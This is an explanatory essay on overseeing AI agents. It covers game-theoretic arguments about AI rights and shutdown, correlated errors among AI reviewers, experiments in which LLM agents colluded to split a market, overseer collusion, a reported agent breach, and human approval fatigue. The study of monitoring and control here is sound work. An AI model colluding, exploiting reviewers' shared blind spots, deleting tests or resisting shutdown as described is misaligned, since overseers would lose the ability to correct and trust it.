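Besides refusing illegal orders, officials restrain a government by asking for written instructions, raising objections, delaying, consulting other departments and occasionally talking to journalists. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter follow the sociologist Max Weber in treating officials' partial independence from their political leaders as a structural feature of modern government.

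Leaks are the clearest benefit of this friction. The public learned of the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq because people inside the government spoke up. Agents will not do this by default, since governments will have them built to protect secrets. Delay also helps, because somebody who learns of an unlawful plan in time can ask a court to forbid it. If agents carry out the plan within minutes, the victims can only sue afterwards, which is harder and may not repair the damage.

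Friction hinders lawful policies as much as unlawful ones. An official who delays an illegal surveillance programme can also delay a benefit that voters chose at the last election. The agenda accepts that a president has a legitimate interest in carrying out policy, and that agents could make public services faster and more responsive. Its three authors disagree about how much AI a government should use.

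Law-following agents would refuse illegal orders and carry out lawful ones at full speed. But human officials also resist orders that are legal but repugnant, and a law-following agent would not. Many of the worst things governments have done were lawful at the time. Whether losing that resistance is acceptable depends partly on how well courts and legislatures keep bad orders from being legal.

O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask which kinds of friction are worth keeping, and whether engineers could build some of them into agents. An agent might automatically comply with court orders, give a congressional committee real-time updates or report certain abuses to Congress. Requiring a human to approve an action might keep an individual accountable. They pose these as research questions and don't claim that any of the mechanisms would work. An automatic report to Congress could expose legitimate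 secrets, and a president who controls the agents would have a strong incentive to disable it. The simplest option may be to delay the most coercive actions, which would give courts time to intervene without requiring anyone to predict which orders will turn out to be unlawful.

### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein propose making sanctions work on AI systems themselves by giving the systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongful harm, as corporations already can. The proposal concerns future systems of roughly human ability that plan strategically and have goals that conflict with their owners'. Its purpose is human safety, so the argument doesn't depend on whether an AI is conscious or can suffer.

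They start with a game between humans and AIs. Each side can attack the other, or ignore it and pursue its own aims. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down or reprogramming it. The table lists the AI's payoff first. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their size.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

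If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and so do humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each have gotten 3,000 by keeping the peace. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

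A right not to be shut down is a fragile remedy in Salib and Goldstein's model. It lets humans exploit an obedient AI but makes them leave it some amount *T*, so humans keep 5,000 − *T*. The AI prefers obeying to attacking only if *T* is above 1,000. Humans prefer exploiting the AI to ignoring it only if 5,000 − *T* is above 3,000, so *T* must be below 2,000. Salib and Goldstein choose 1,500, which works. But if a one-sided attack brings 3,999 instead of 5,000, *T* would have to be above 1,000 and below 999, which is impossible. Humans also cannot convincingly promise to keep honouring the right as AI systems become more capable.

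Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. Humans might offer computing power that an AI can use for its own goals, and receive a cure for a cancer in return. Neither side could rely on a contract not to destroy the other, since the destroyed side could not sue. But billions of small exchanges could make peace worth more than victory. With the payoffs in the table, trade would have to add more than 2,000 to each side's gain from peace before ignoring the other side became the best response to being ignored. Attacking would still be the best response to an expected attack, so each side would also need some confidence in the other's intentions.

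Salib and Goldstein argue that trade also gives an AI property and future income to lose, so fines and other penalties can deter it from fraud or violence as they deter people and corporations. They disagree with the law-following proposal from O'Keefe and colleagues, which imposes duties on AIs without giving them rights. That proposal can omit rights because it relies on training to produce compliance, whereas threats alone would not deter a system with nothing to lose.

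The main objection is that an AI could use its rights to become more dangerous. Money buys computing power, lawyers and human helpers, so the wealth that makes an AI vulnerable to a fine also increases what it can do if it decides to break the law. Salib and Goldstein reply that this is less likely than it seems, because they expect that if the rights affect an AI's behaviour at all, the effect will be beneficial on balance. Their reply depends on the gains from trade staying large. They argue that people may still have something to sell when AI is better at every task, because an AI's time may become so valuable that it gains by leaving less valuable tasks to humans. A system strong enough to defeat humanity reliably might need nothing from people, and Salib and Goldstein place such systems outside their model.

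The proposal would also do little about henchmen. A henchman breaks the law to further its principal's aims, and fining the henchman itself would deter it only if it wanted the money for something, such as serving that principal later. Rights are better suited to a system with lasting goals that its developers failed to prevent or correct. To reassure such a system, the rights would have to be hard for humans to withdraw, so granting them would be hard to reverse if it turned out to be a mistake.

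## Using AI agents to check other AI agents

Even if punishment does not deter an agent, a second agent with the power to block its actions can still stop it. Companies already use AI this way. At Anthropic, for instance, an automated Claude reviewer reads code changes before anyone can merge them.

### The case for AI reviewers

People cannot review agents' decisions as fast as agents make them. In August 2026, Anthropic's internal agents made 370 decisions a second. If a person needed ten seconds to judge each one, Anthropic would need 3,700 reviewers working at all hours. An AI reviewer can screen an action before it runs, with little delay.

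Another advantage of AI checkers is consistent attention. Someone who has approved two hundred harmless commands will probably read the next one less carefully, whereas a model runs the same procedure on every command. It can also read the full record of a session when a busy engineer would read only the summary.

AI review is also likely to be much cheaper than human review, so a company can afford to check actions that it would never pay a person to check. Those actions would otherwise go unchecked, so even a reviewer that misses one bad action in ten is a large improvement.

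### Rivals without rival interests

Madison wanted the people who check power to have something to lose if an abuse succeeded. An AI reviewer loses nothing when it approves a bad action. If it objects, it does so because of its training or instructions. This may be enough, since a human auditor can also be conscientious without a personal stake. But the check then depends on the reviewer's training, which the agent under review may share.

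Suppose a company uses one model both to repair the export button and to review the repair. The two copies have different instructions, but any fault in the model affects both. If the model tends to treat deleted tests as harmless because of its training, the coding agent may delete a test and the reviewer may approve the change. Venice had a similar problem when it filled separate offices from one nobility. If the model also had a lasting goal of its own, both copies would share it, and the reviewer would have a reason to approve actions that served that goal.

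Different companies may train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods, so testing is needed to find out whether those models make different mistakes.

### How often reviewers fail together

Suppose three AI reviewers examine every action, each misses 10% of bad actions, and any one of them can block an action. A bad action gets through only if all three miss it. If their failures are independent, this happens for 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of bad actions.

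Now suppose half of each reviewer's failures have a common cause, such as a blind spot that all three acquired in training. All three then miss the same 5% of bad actions, and each independently misses roughly another 5%. Together they miss about 0.05 + 0.05³, or just over 5%, which is fifty times the independent figure and half of what a single reviewer would miss. Adding a hundred reviewers with the same blind spot would not bring this below 5%. If only a tenth of the failures had a common cause, the three would miss 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 1.1%.

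An assumption of one half is not extreme. It implies a correlation of about 0.47 between the errors of any two reviewers, where 0 means their errors are unrelated and 1 means they always err together. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured a higher average correlation, 0.56, among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three models from different companies. When judging which of two answers was better, the models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

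Models that make the same mistakes are less likely to catch each other's errors, and this problem may get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

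By a standard formula, a panel of *n* judges with average correlation *ρ* carries as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to classify how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar judges could not raise this figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Changing the prompts made little difference. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

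Majority voting is an unfavourable test of AI panels, however, because several wrong judges can outvote a right one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A panel in which any one reviewer can block an action acts on a correct objection even if only one reviewer raises it.

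In Kohli's data, the judges were individually wrong on about a third of the 1,000 questions, but all nine were wrong on only 51. Stopping work whenever any judge objected would therefore be a large improvement on relying on one judge, though nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one question. All nine were right on only 290 questions, so a company that followed this rule would stop work very often.

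None of these experiments had models review an agent's actions. Models may share more or fewer errors when they look for harmful commands than when they answer exam questions or compare texts.

### Making reviewers more independent

Using models of different ability helps more than using the best models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models' errors had a correlation of about 0.4 with each other, but only 0.07 with the errors of small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

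Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9, but the small models made more mistakes. On one dataset, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% on their own. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time, against 68.0% for the three models.

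Reviewers could also look at different evidence. One might read the agent's plan, another its commands and a third the finished code, since each can reveal faults that the others don't. A fixed program that refuses all connections to unknown servers would make the checks more independent because it does not rely on a model's judgment, but it would also block some legitimate work.

A company can measure how much its reviewers' misses overlap by planting known bad actions and recording which ones each reviewer misses. It could then use its own figure in the calculation above instead of the assumed half. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples for the same purpose when models judge answers.

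### Published rules, monitoring and penalties

A company could surround its agents with rules and penalties instead of looking for reviewers with the right motives. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Institutional AI* because human institutions rely partly on conscience, emotion and reputation, and AI systems may have no dependable equivalent. A rule in their sense tells an agent what it must not do, as an instruction in a prompt does, but also states a consequence for breaking it.

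The design starts with a public, machine-readable document that lists the rules, the possible penalties and the ways back to good standing. A monitoring component, the Oracle, compares the agents' visible behaviour with the rules. The Controller imposes penalties, but only those listed in the document. A log that nobody can alter records each step. An agent might move from active to warned, then fined and finally suspended, and return to active if its conduct improves.

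In a companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) state that penalties should deter violations when *pS* is at least Δπ, where *p* is the chance that a violation leads to a penalty, *S* is the expected loss from the penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from the violation. If collusion earns a firm an extra $300 and the monitor catches it half the time, the penalty must be at least $600.

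They tested the approach in a simulated market. Two AI agents ran competing firms that could both make the same two products. In each round, the agents could see past prices, quantities and profits, and chose how much of each product to make. Prices fell as total output rose. The firms could collude by each leaving one product to the other, which would keep prices high. Lin and colleagues had found in 2024 that AI agents divide a market in this way without being told to.

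The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the agents simply pursued profit. In the second, their prompts also contained a fixed text that banned collusion. In the third, the Oracle and the Controller watched the market, issued warnings and fined firms 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. They could also suspend firms, and the agents received a notice about their standing every round. Each condition had 90 runs, divided among the six possible pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, including each model paired with itself. The collusion score, from 0 to 4, measures how much more the firms specialised, and how much more concentrated each product's market became, than would be expected under competition.

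| | No governance | Written ban | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban had little effect on average, and two GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. Monitoring and penalties reduced the score in all six pairings, but the agents did not comply just from reading about the penalties. The reduction came through constant enforcement, with 427 fines and 303 warnings, and at least one measure in 81 of the 90 runs.

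These fines worked on agents that own nothing because the agents' assigned goal was profit. An agent that repairs software has no comparable quantity for a monitor to reduce. The market was also unusually easy to monitor because every price and quantity was public. The Oracle looked for specialisation and concentration, which the collusion score also measures, so the agents may partly have learned to keep those numbers down. The fall in profits suggests that competition did increase, but the fines account for some of that fall. Every firm in this condition also received an updated notice each round, while the written ban never changed, so the notices may explain part of the difference between the two conditions.

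The result is evidence against relying on rival agents to restrain each other. The two rival firms both gained from dividing the market, and the customers who lost had no agent acting for them. Using models from different companies did not help either. Without governance, the mixed pairs had an average score of 3.22 and the same-model pairs 2.98. Collusion fell when an outside monitor with no share in the profits intervened. That monitor was a fixed program with no language model, so the experiment supports checking agents with simple code more than checking them with other agents.

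### AgentCity and its three branches

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) applies the separation of powers to a large economy of agents with many owners. Agents make the rules, software carries them out, and people judge disputes. The rules are smart contracts, programs on a public blockchain that run exactly as written. Ruan and Zhang reason that people cannot inspect how an agent thinks, but they can read a contract it helped write.

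A rule begins as an agent's proposal to divide a job into tasks, each with a budget, a deadline and a quality standard. The proposal needs five sponsors. Agents debate it and then vote by ranking the alternatives, and at least 60% of them must vote. Software then checks the winning proposal against a constitution written by people. Agents then bid for the tasks.

| Branch | What it can block | What it cannot do |
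|---|---|---|
| Agents, as lawmakers | Proposals without enough sponsors or votes, and work outside the terms they have set | Change the constitution or the formula for their own reputations |
| Software | Unconstitutional rules, tasks without a locked record of the work, and output that fails its checks | Change the rules |
| People, as judges | Any agent, by freezing it, and misconduct, by penalising the agent's owner | Write the rules for tasks or carry tasks out |

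The design gets its separate interests from people. Every agent has a human owner who puts down a deposit, which a panel of human judges can take if the agent misbehaves. The agent doesn't have to care about the money, because the owner does and can correct or withdraw the agent. Other owners also have a reason to want cheats caught, since failed projects put everyone's funding at risk. This source of rivalry disappears when one company owns all the agents, as Anthropic does on its internal platform.

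If the human judges do nothing, two automatic safeguards remain. The software freezes a task when an agent's behaviour departs too far from its usual pattern. It also updates each agent's reputation after every task, as a weighted average of the old reputation and the latest performance score, so agents that do poor work win fewer bids. But the software can only freeze tasks when behaviour looks abnormal, and it can only lower reputations for faults its tests detect. Ruan and Zhang concede that the design has no defence if the judges are corrupt and most agents are hostile. The agents would pass harmful contracts, and the software would enforce them.

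The design also depends on four built-in "clerk" agents being trustworthy. They register participants, run the debates, supply the evidence and turn approved proposals into contracts. Ruan and Zhang leave the risk that these agents are corrupted for future work, although a clerk that selects the evidence could influence every vote.

AgentCity is mostly a proposal so far. The main experiment was still running when Ruan and Zhang wrote, and they describe all their claims as hypotheses. They had completed only pilot studies with five agents and mock contracts, in which different forms of governance produced measurably different results. The full plan is for 200 agents over 200 rounds, with 15% of the agents adversarial, and a further experiment with up to 1,000 agents. A fixed decision rule will stand in for the human judges, so even a successful result would be little evidence of how real judges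 would cope with the caseload.

### Who checks the checker

If an agent needs a reviewer because nobody can be sure it will behave, an AI reviewer seems to need its own reviewer, and so on. Adding reviewers never removes the doubt, because the last one is always unchecked. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also cite research warning that overseers can collude with one another, and agents did join one another in the Hugging Face breach.

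One reply is that a person may need to check only the top of the chain. Each layer handles most cases and passes the doubtful ones upwards. In Anthropic's system, which works this way, agents make well over 200 million decisions a week, and about 50 cases a week reach people. Human organisations work similarly. A chief executive employs accountants and hires auditors to examine their work, rather than reading every invoice.

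The weakness of this reply is that the person at the top sees only what the lower layers pass on. If all the layers share a blind spot, the most important cases never reach that person, who can't tell from a short list of doubtful cases whether the agents are behaving well or the reviewers are failing. The person therefore also has to look at actions that no reviewer flagged. Random samples reveal common faults but not rare ones. If one unflagged action in a million is harmful, someone who reads 1,000 a week will see one about every 19 years. Planting bad actions is more informative about rare faults because it shows how many get past each layer, but only for the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant.

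In Madison's system, no branch is above the others. Each branch checks the rest, and elections make all of them answer to the public. AgentCity borrows this idea for its judges by letting two-thirds of the panel take away a colleague's deposit. AI reviewers could check one another in the same way, which would avoid an endless chain of reviewers. But reviewers with the same blind spot would approve each other's mistakes, so the group needs at least one member, either a person or a fixed program, that fails for different reasons.

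## Overseeing an agent that is faster and more capable than its overseers

A person at the top of a chain of reviewers can act only on what they understand. Suppose an agent gives an engineer a change to the company's encryption code that she cannot follow. Even if she is independent of the agent and has the authority to refuse the change, she has no good basis for deciding. Her understanding does not grow as the agent becomes more capable, so comprehension could become the weakest of the five conditions.

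### Rost's argument from mental parity

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume that rulers and the people they rule have roughly equal mental abilities. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if citizens can follow and accept the reasons for it. Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in your life. People can control such power only if they notice when someone abuses it. Joseph Raz allows that people may obey an authority whose reasoning they can't follow, but they must still be able to judge its track record. Rost thinks theorists never examined this assumption because it had always held.

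He tests it on an imagined superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human institution, which has a limited role in government such as checking compliance with treaties. A constitution confines it to that task, and human institutions can suspend it and must renew its mandate from time to time. Rost also grants that it tries to do its job. He then applies six requirements:

| Requirement | Question | Rost's finding |
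|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Can citizens contest and control it? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Structural failure that better design might repair |
| Resilience | Does government keep working if it fails? | Structural failure that better design might repair |
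| Accountability | Must it explain itself and face sanctions? | Failure that technical progress might resolve |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Unsolved, and dependent on technical progress |

Better technology would not remove a structural failure, because it comes from the gap in ability between the agent and its overseers. Several AI systems that check one another could remove the single point of failure, but only if they fail for different reasons. An independent body could enforce the limits of the mandate. Legitimacy and non-domination are harder to secure, because nobody has worked out what it would mean to contest the decisions of a system whose reasoning people cannot follow.

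In existing institutions, these requirements act largely as separate checks. If a central bank explains itself badly, a legislature can still question and replace the bank's leaders. Rost argues that under extreme asymmetry legitimacy, accountability and non-domination fail together, because all three depend on the overseers' ability to assess the system for themselves. The engineer with the encryption change faces a small version of this problem. If she can't follow the change, she can't judge the agent's explanation of it either, and she won't know when to withdraw the agent's access. Her company nominally has three safeguards, but they all depend on her expertise.

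One objection to Rost's framework is that a system beyond human understanding will obviously fail a test that requires understanding. Rost replies that the framework isn't biased towards failure, because its results for existing institutions are mixed. But people can understand all of those institutions reasonably well, so the results can't confirm what would happen with one that people can't understand.

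Rost's case is also very different from that of an agent at work, which takes orders from people and does not govern them. A coding agent doesn't need a right to rule, and a competent programmer can usually read its code. Rost distinguishes opacity, where people lack the tools or access to see how a system reasons, from incomprehensibility, where they could not follow the reasoning even if they saw all of it. The problem with today's agents is mainly opacity, which better tools could reduce. The joint failure of checks is more relevant to these agents, since Rost expects it wherever a system's lead over its overseers grows faster than their tools for understanding it.

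### What lets non-experts oversee experts

People often oversee experts whose work they could not do. Legislatures leave monetary policy to central banks because elected politicians are tempted to boost the economy in the short term even when that causes inflation. Most legislators could not set interest rates well, but they can see whether inflation is near its target. They can also question the bank's leaders with the help of staff economists, appoint new leaders or change the bank's mandate.

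Judges are experts too, but Rost points out that a diligent reader can follow even a 200-page judgment. A higher court can also overturn it. Courts that rely on outside expertise may get less explanation than they give. In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether an offender will commit further crimes, in sentencing. COMPAS is a simple statistical model that people could understand, but its developer kept its workings a trade secret. The court required warnings about the tool's limits and let it inform sentences but not determine them. Later research found that COMPAS predicted no better than untrained volunteers with very little information. The judges could keep the program in an advisory role because they could decide the cases without it.

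Oversight of human experts relies on track records, stated reasons and mandates that somebody can revoke. An AI agent can supply each of these to some extent.

A track record is the easiest evidence to collect, because a company can run an agent on thousands of test tasks in a day. But even a long clean record is weak evidence about rare failures. If an agent fails at a rate *p*, the chance that it completes *n* independent tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 tasks without a serious failure, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 1,000, and an agent with that rate would fail about 100 times in its next 100,000 tasks. The record also applies only to similar work, and a new version of the model needs its own. Central banks are easier to judge, since inflation is public and legislators know what they want it to be. Rost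 worries that a much more capable system could influence the measures people use to judge it, or be the only one able to tell whether those measures still capture what people care about.

Agents also state reasons fluently, and a reason can be worth checking even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. If the agent says the export button failed because a colleague renamed a function, the engineer can check whether the function was renamed. A stated reason is less useful when the engineer is worried that the agent has left something out.

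An agent's mandate is simpler to revoke than a central banker's. Rost writes that a superintelligence can't be replaced the way personnel can, but a company can replace an ordinary coding agent with another model. It is harder to know when to revoke the mandate and to manage without the agents afterwards. Once agents have replaced the staff who used to do the work, switching them off stops the work as well.

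### Speed without superior intelligence

Agents can also outpace their overseers without being smarter than them. OpenAI's agents exchanged about 70,000 messages in the episode that led to the Hugging Face breach. If one person took 30 seconds to read and understand each message, reading them all would take about 583 hours, or 73 eight-hour days.

More readers can solve part of this problem but would not help with messages that nobody understands. Seventy-three readers could finish reading the messages in a day. But each would see only about 960 of them, and a plan that the agents discussed across hundreds of messages might look harmless to every reader.

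Investigators can take longer if they only want to know what happened. According to Platformer, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on the Hugging Face attack and produced a 91-page report. Working eight hours a day and spending 30 seconds on each message, they could have read about 17,000 messages, a quarter of the total. An investigation like this can help a company correct its agents, but it comes too late to stop the attack.

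Much of the apparent speed comes from the number of agents. Anthropic's 370 decisions a second came from about 30,000 agents, or one decision per agent every 81 seconds on average. A person could keep up with one such agent, but not with all 30,000. A company could slow its agents down or assign more people to them, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that effective oversight is costly and can undermine the main reason for using agents, which is that they work on their own.

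### Kill switches and rollback

If people can't read everything, they might rely on a kill switch, which shuts an agent down, and on rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state. The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that a person can use a stop button or something similar to bring them to a halt "in a safe state".

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this will work well for agents. Somebody has to specify in advance which events trigger an automatic kill switch, and an agent in an unfamiliar situation may cause harm that nobody foresaw. An alarm for mass deletion, for example, would not go off if the agent changed one digit in each bank account number. Rollback requires a safe state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action. Restoring a backup can recover a deleted file, but it can't make a leaked password secret again.

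Gardhouse and colleagues are mainly concerned with unforeseen events and irreversible acts, and delay makes both worse. If nobody designed an automatic trigger for the event, a person has to notice it, understand it and stop the agent, which keeps acting in the meantime. Stopping can also do damage. If someone halts an agent halfway through moving customer records between databases, some customers may end up in both and others in neither.

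But people may have had time to stop the attack at Hugging Face. WeLiveSecurity, a security company's blog, reports that a presentation at the Black Hat security conference dispelled the idea that the attack was too fast to stop, and it blames people for failing to control the agents. If that is right, a kill switch could have helped, provided somebody was watching and knew when to use it.

### The case that oversight can keep up

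Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that discussions of AI risk focus too much on intelligence. They think power, the ability to change one's environment, matters more. An AI system can become more capable without becoming more powerful if people limit what it can reach. They also doubt that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI.

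They reply that few real tasks require superhuman reaction speed, and that engineers already handle those that do. In a nuclear reactor, narrow automated tools do the fast work while people keep control of the overall system. This works because engineers can specify in advance which conditions are dangerous, as they can for a payment agent that must never spend more than $500 a day. It works less well for an agent with a broad goal and many tools, because nobody can list all the dangerous conditions.

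Another reply is that results are often easier to check than to produce. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number may take a computer years, but multiplying a proposed pair takes an instant. Similarly, an engineer who could not have found the fault in the export button can click it to see whether it works. Narayanan and Kapoor mention formal verification, which proves mathematically that code meets its specification. Engineers now use it on code written by AI. Someone who relies on such a proof needs to understand the specification but not the code.

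This is a strong reply for work with a clear standard, but a working button does not show that the agent left the customer database alone. Showing that nothing bad has happened is usually harder than showing that something good has. In May 2026, for example, Google claimed that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, noted that public versions of simple operating systems are easy to find, and that Google had not reported any analysis of whether its agents had copied one. Outsiders could not check, because Google had released neither the code nor the logs. Some work has no clear standard of success. It may take years to see whether a research plan or a hiring policy was good, and reviewers may lose the skill to judge such work if they stop doing it themselves.

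Overseers can also use AI tools. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest having simple, reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones. A program could search the 70,000 messages and flag 2% of them, or 1,400, which one person could read in under 12 hours. That person can check every flagged message against the original, so false alarms do little harm. Harmful messages that the program misses are more dangerous. If the person also reads 500 random unflagged messages and finds nothing wrong, up to about 0.6% of the unflagged messages, or roughly 400, could still plausibly be harmful, by the same calculation as for track records.

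Limits on access may be the best reply, because they work even if nobody understands the agent. An agent that has no means of payment cannot spend money, however clever it is. Narayanan and Kapoor borrow several such limits from other fields:

- Least privilege gives a system only the access its task requires.
- Circuit breakers halt operations automatically when a measurement passes a set threshold.
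- Reversible actions let people undo what an agent has done, for instance because the system keeps deleted files for a month.

These limits still allow harm within the permitted area. A coding agent must be able to change code, so it can also introduce a security flaw. Access also tends to grow. Rost describes three ways in which a superintelligence's mandate could expand, and each has a counterpart in the workplace. A manager may extend an agent's access because it has done well. Somebody may give it emergency access during an outage and never withdraw it. The boundaries of a task are also often unclear, since repairing the export button might require changing the billing code. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay warns that companies will always be tempted to hand over larger tasks from end to end, which makes the work harder to follow and control. It predicts that the resulting risks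 will discourage them, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), published in AI as Normal Technology after the Hugging Face breach, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that known control methods would have prevented the breach and that OpenAI did not take adequate precautions. But they also write that controlling agents is "not a solved problem", and that control can keep pace with more capable agents only if companies invest in research, turn existing methods into usable tools and reorganise so that staff use them. They are cautiously optimistic that this can happen. They now rely less on market forces and want clearer liability for AI companies and standards for how those companies govern themselves.

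AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the earlier essay's reliance on controlling AI systems without also aligning them, which means making them pursue the goals people intend. The disagreement matters most for agents that could find a way around limits their overseers believe are secure. The Hugging Face breach does little to settle it. If OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, the breach shows what agents can do when limits are poor, but not how well good limits would hold against more capable agents.

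## How much human approval catches

A coding agent with limited access can still do damage, so companies have usually made it show a permission prompt and wait for an engineer to respond. The engineer's power to refuse does little good if she approves the one dangerous command along with the harmless ones.

### Why people stop checking

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more an automated system can do, the less its operators practise the work and know about what the system is doing, which leaves them less prepared to step in when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies her argument to AI agents. It also cites Ben Green, a critic of policies that rely on human oversight of algorithms. The objection is that policymakers specify what overseers must do but rarely consider whether people can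 realistically do it.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. An engineer might read a command, find it odd and allow it anyway because the agent is usually right. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention from approving many requests in a row. By the fiftieth request, the engineer may not read the command at all. A break might restore her attention, but she could still trust the agent too much.

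Approval prompts also give people little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had approved every action automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. The reports only include cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often approval works.

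Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully review most or all of the code, 61% often approve at least one type of action without close review, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain secrets. Among the other developers, 67% did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to often approve actions this way (70%, compared with 43% of those who hadn't). This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, though the survey can't show what causes it.

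### The test with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of permission prompts. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode's AI reviewer.

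The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the AI reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. The AI reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the AI reviewer allowed. The other two numbers in this table follow by subtraction:

| | AI reviewer blocked | AI reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

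If either the testers or the AI reviewer could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the AI reviewer alone. The testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the AI reviewer caught, but only 5% of those it missed. The commands the AI reviewer missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, so adding a tired person to an AI reviewer gives less protection than you would expect from their separate error rates.

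The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the AI reviewer's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the planted command appeared.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and used the study to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a command deleted the files, so they were probably less careful than an engineer guarding her own customer database. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of what working engineers catch, though they would have to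 catch more than six times as much to match the AI reviewer on these commands. The software developer Simon Willison, in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), accepts that constant approval doesn't keep people safe, but points out that the AI reviewer still missed 11%. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In this experiment, participants without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones and let 94.1% of the necessary ones through. They had only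 18 decisions, each described in plain language, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal. An engineer at work may see hundreds of harmless commands before a dangerous one, so she has far less reason to stay alert.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them approve by reflex. The approval rate is weak evidence of this by itself, because careful and careless reviewers can have nearly the same rate. If 2 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer refuses those two and approves 99.8%. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of dangerous requests and refuses nothing else approves about 99.97%.

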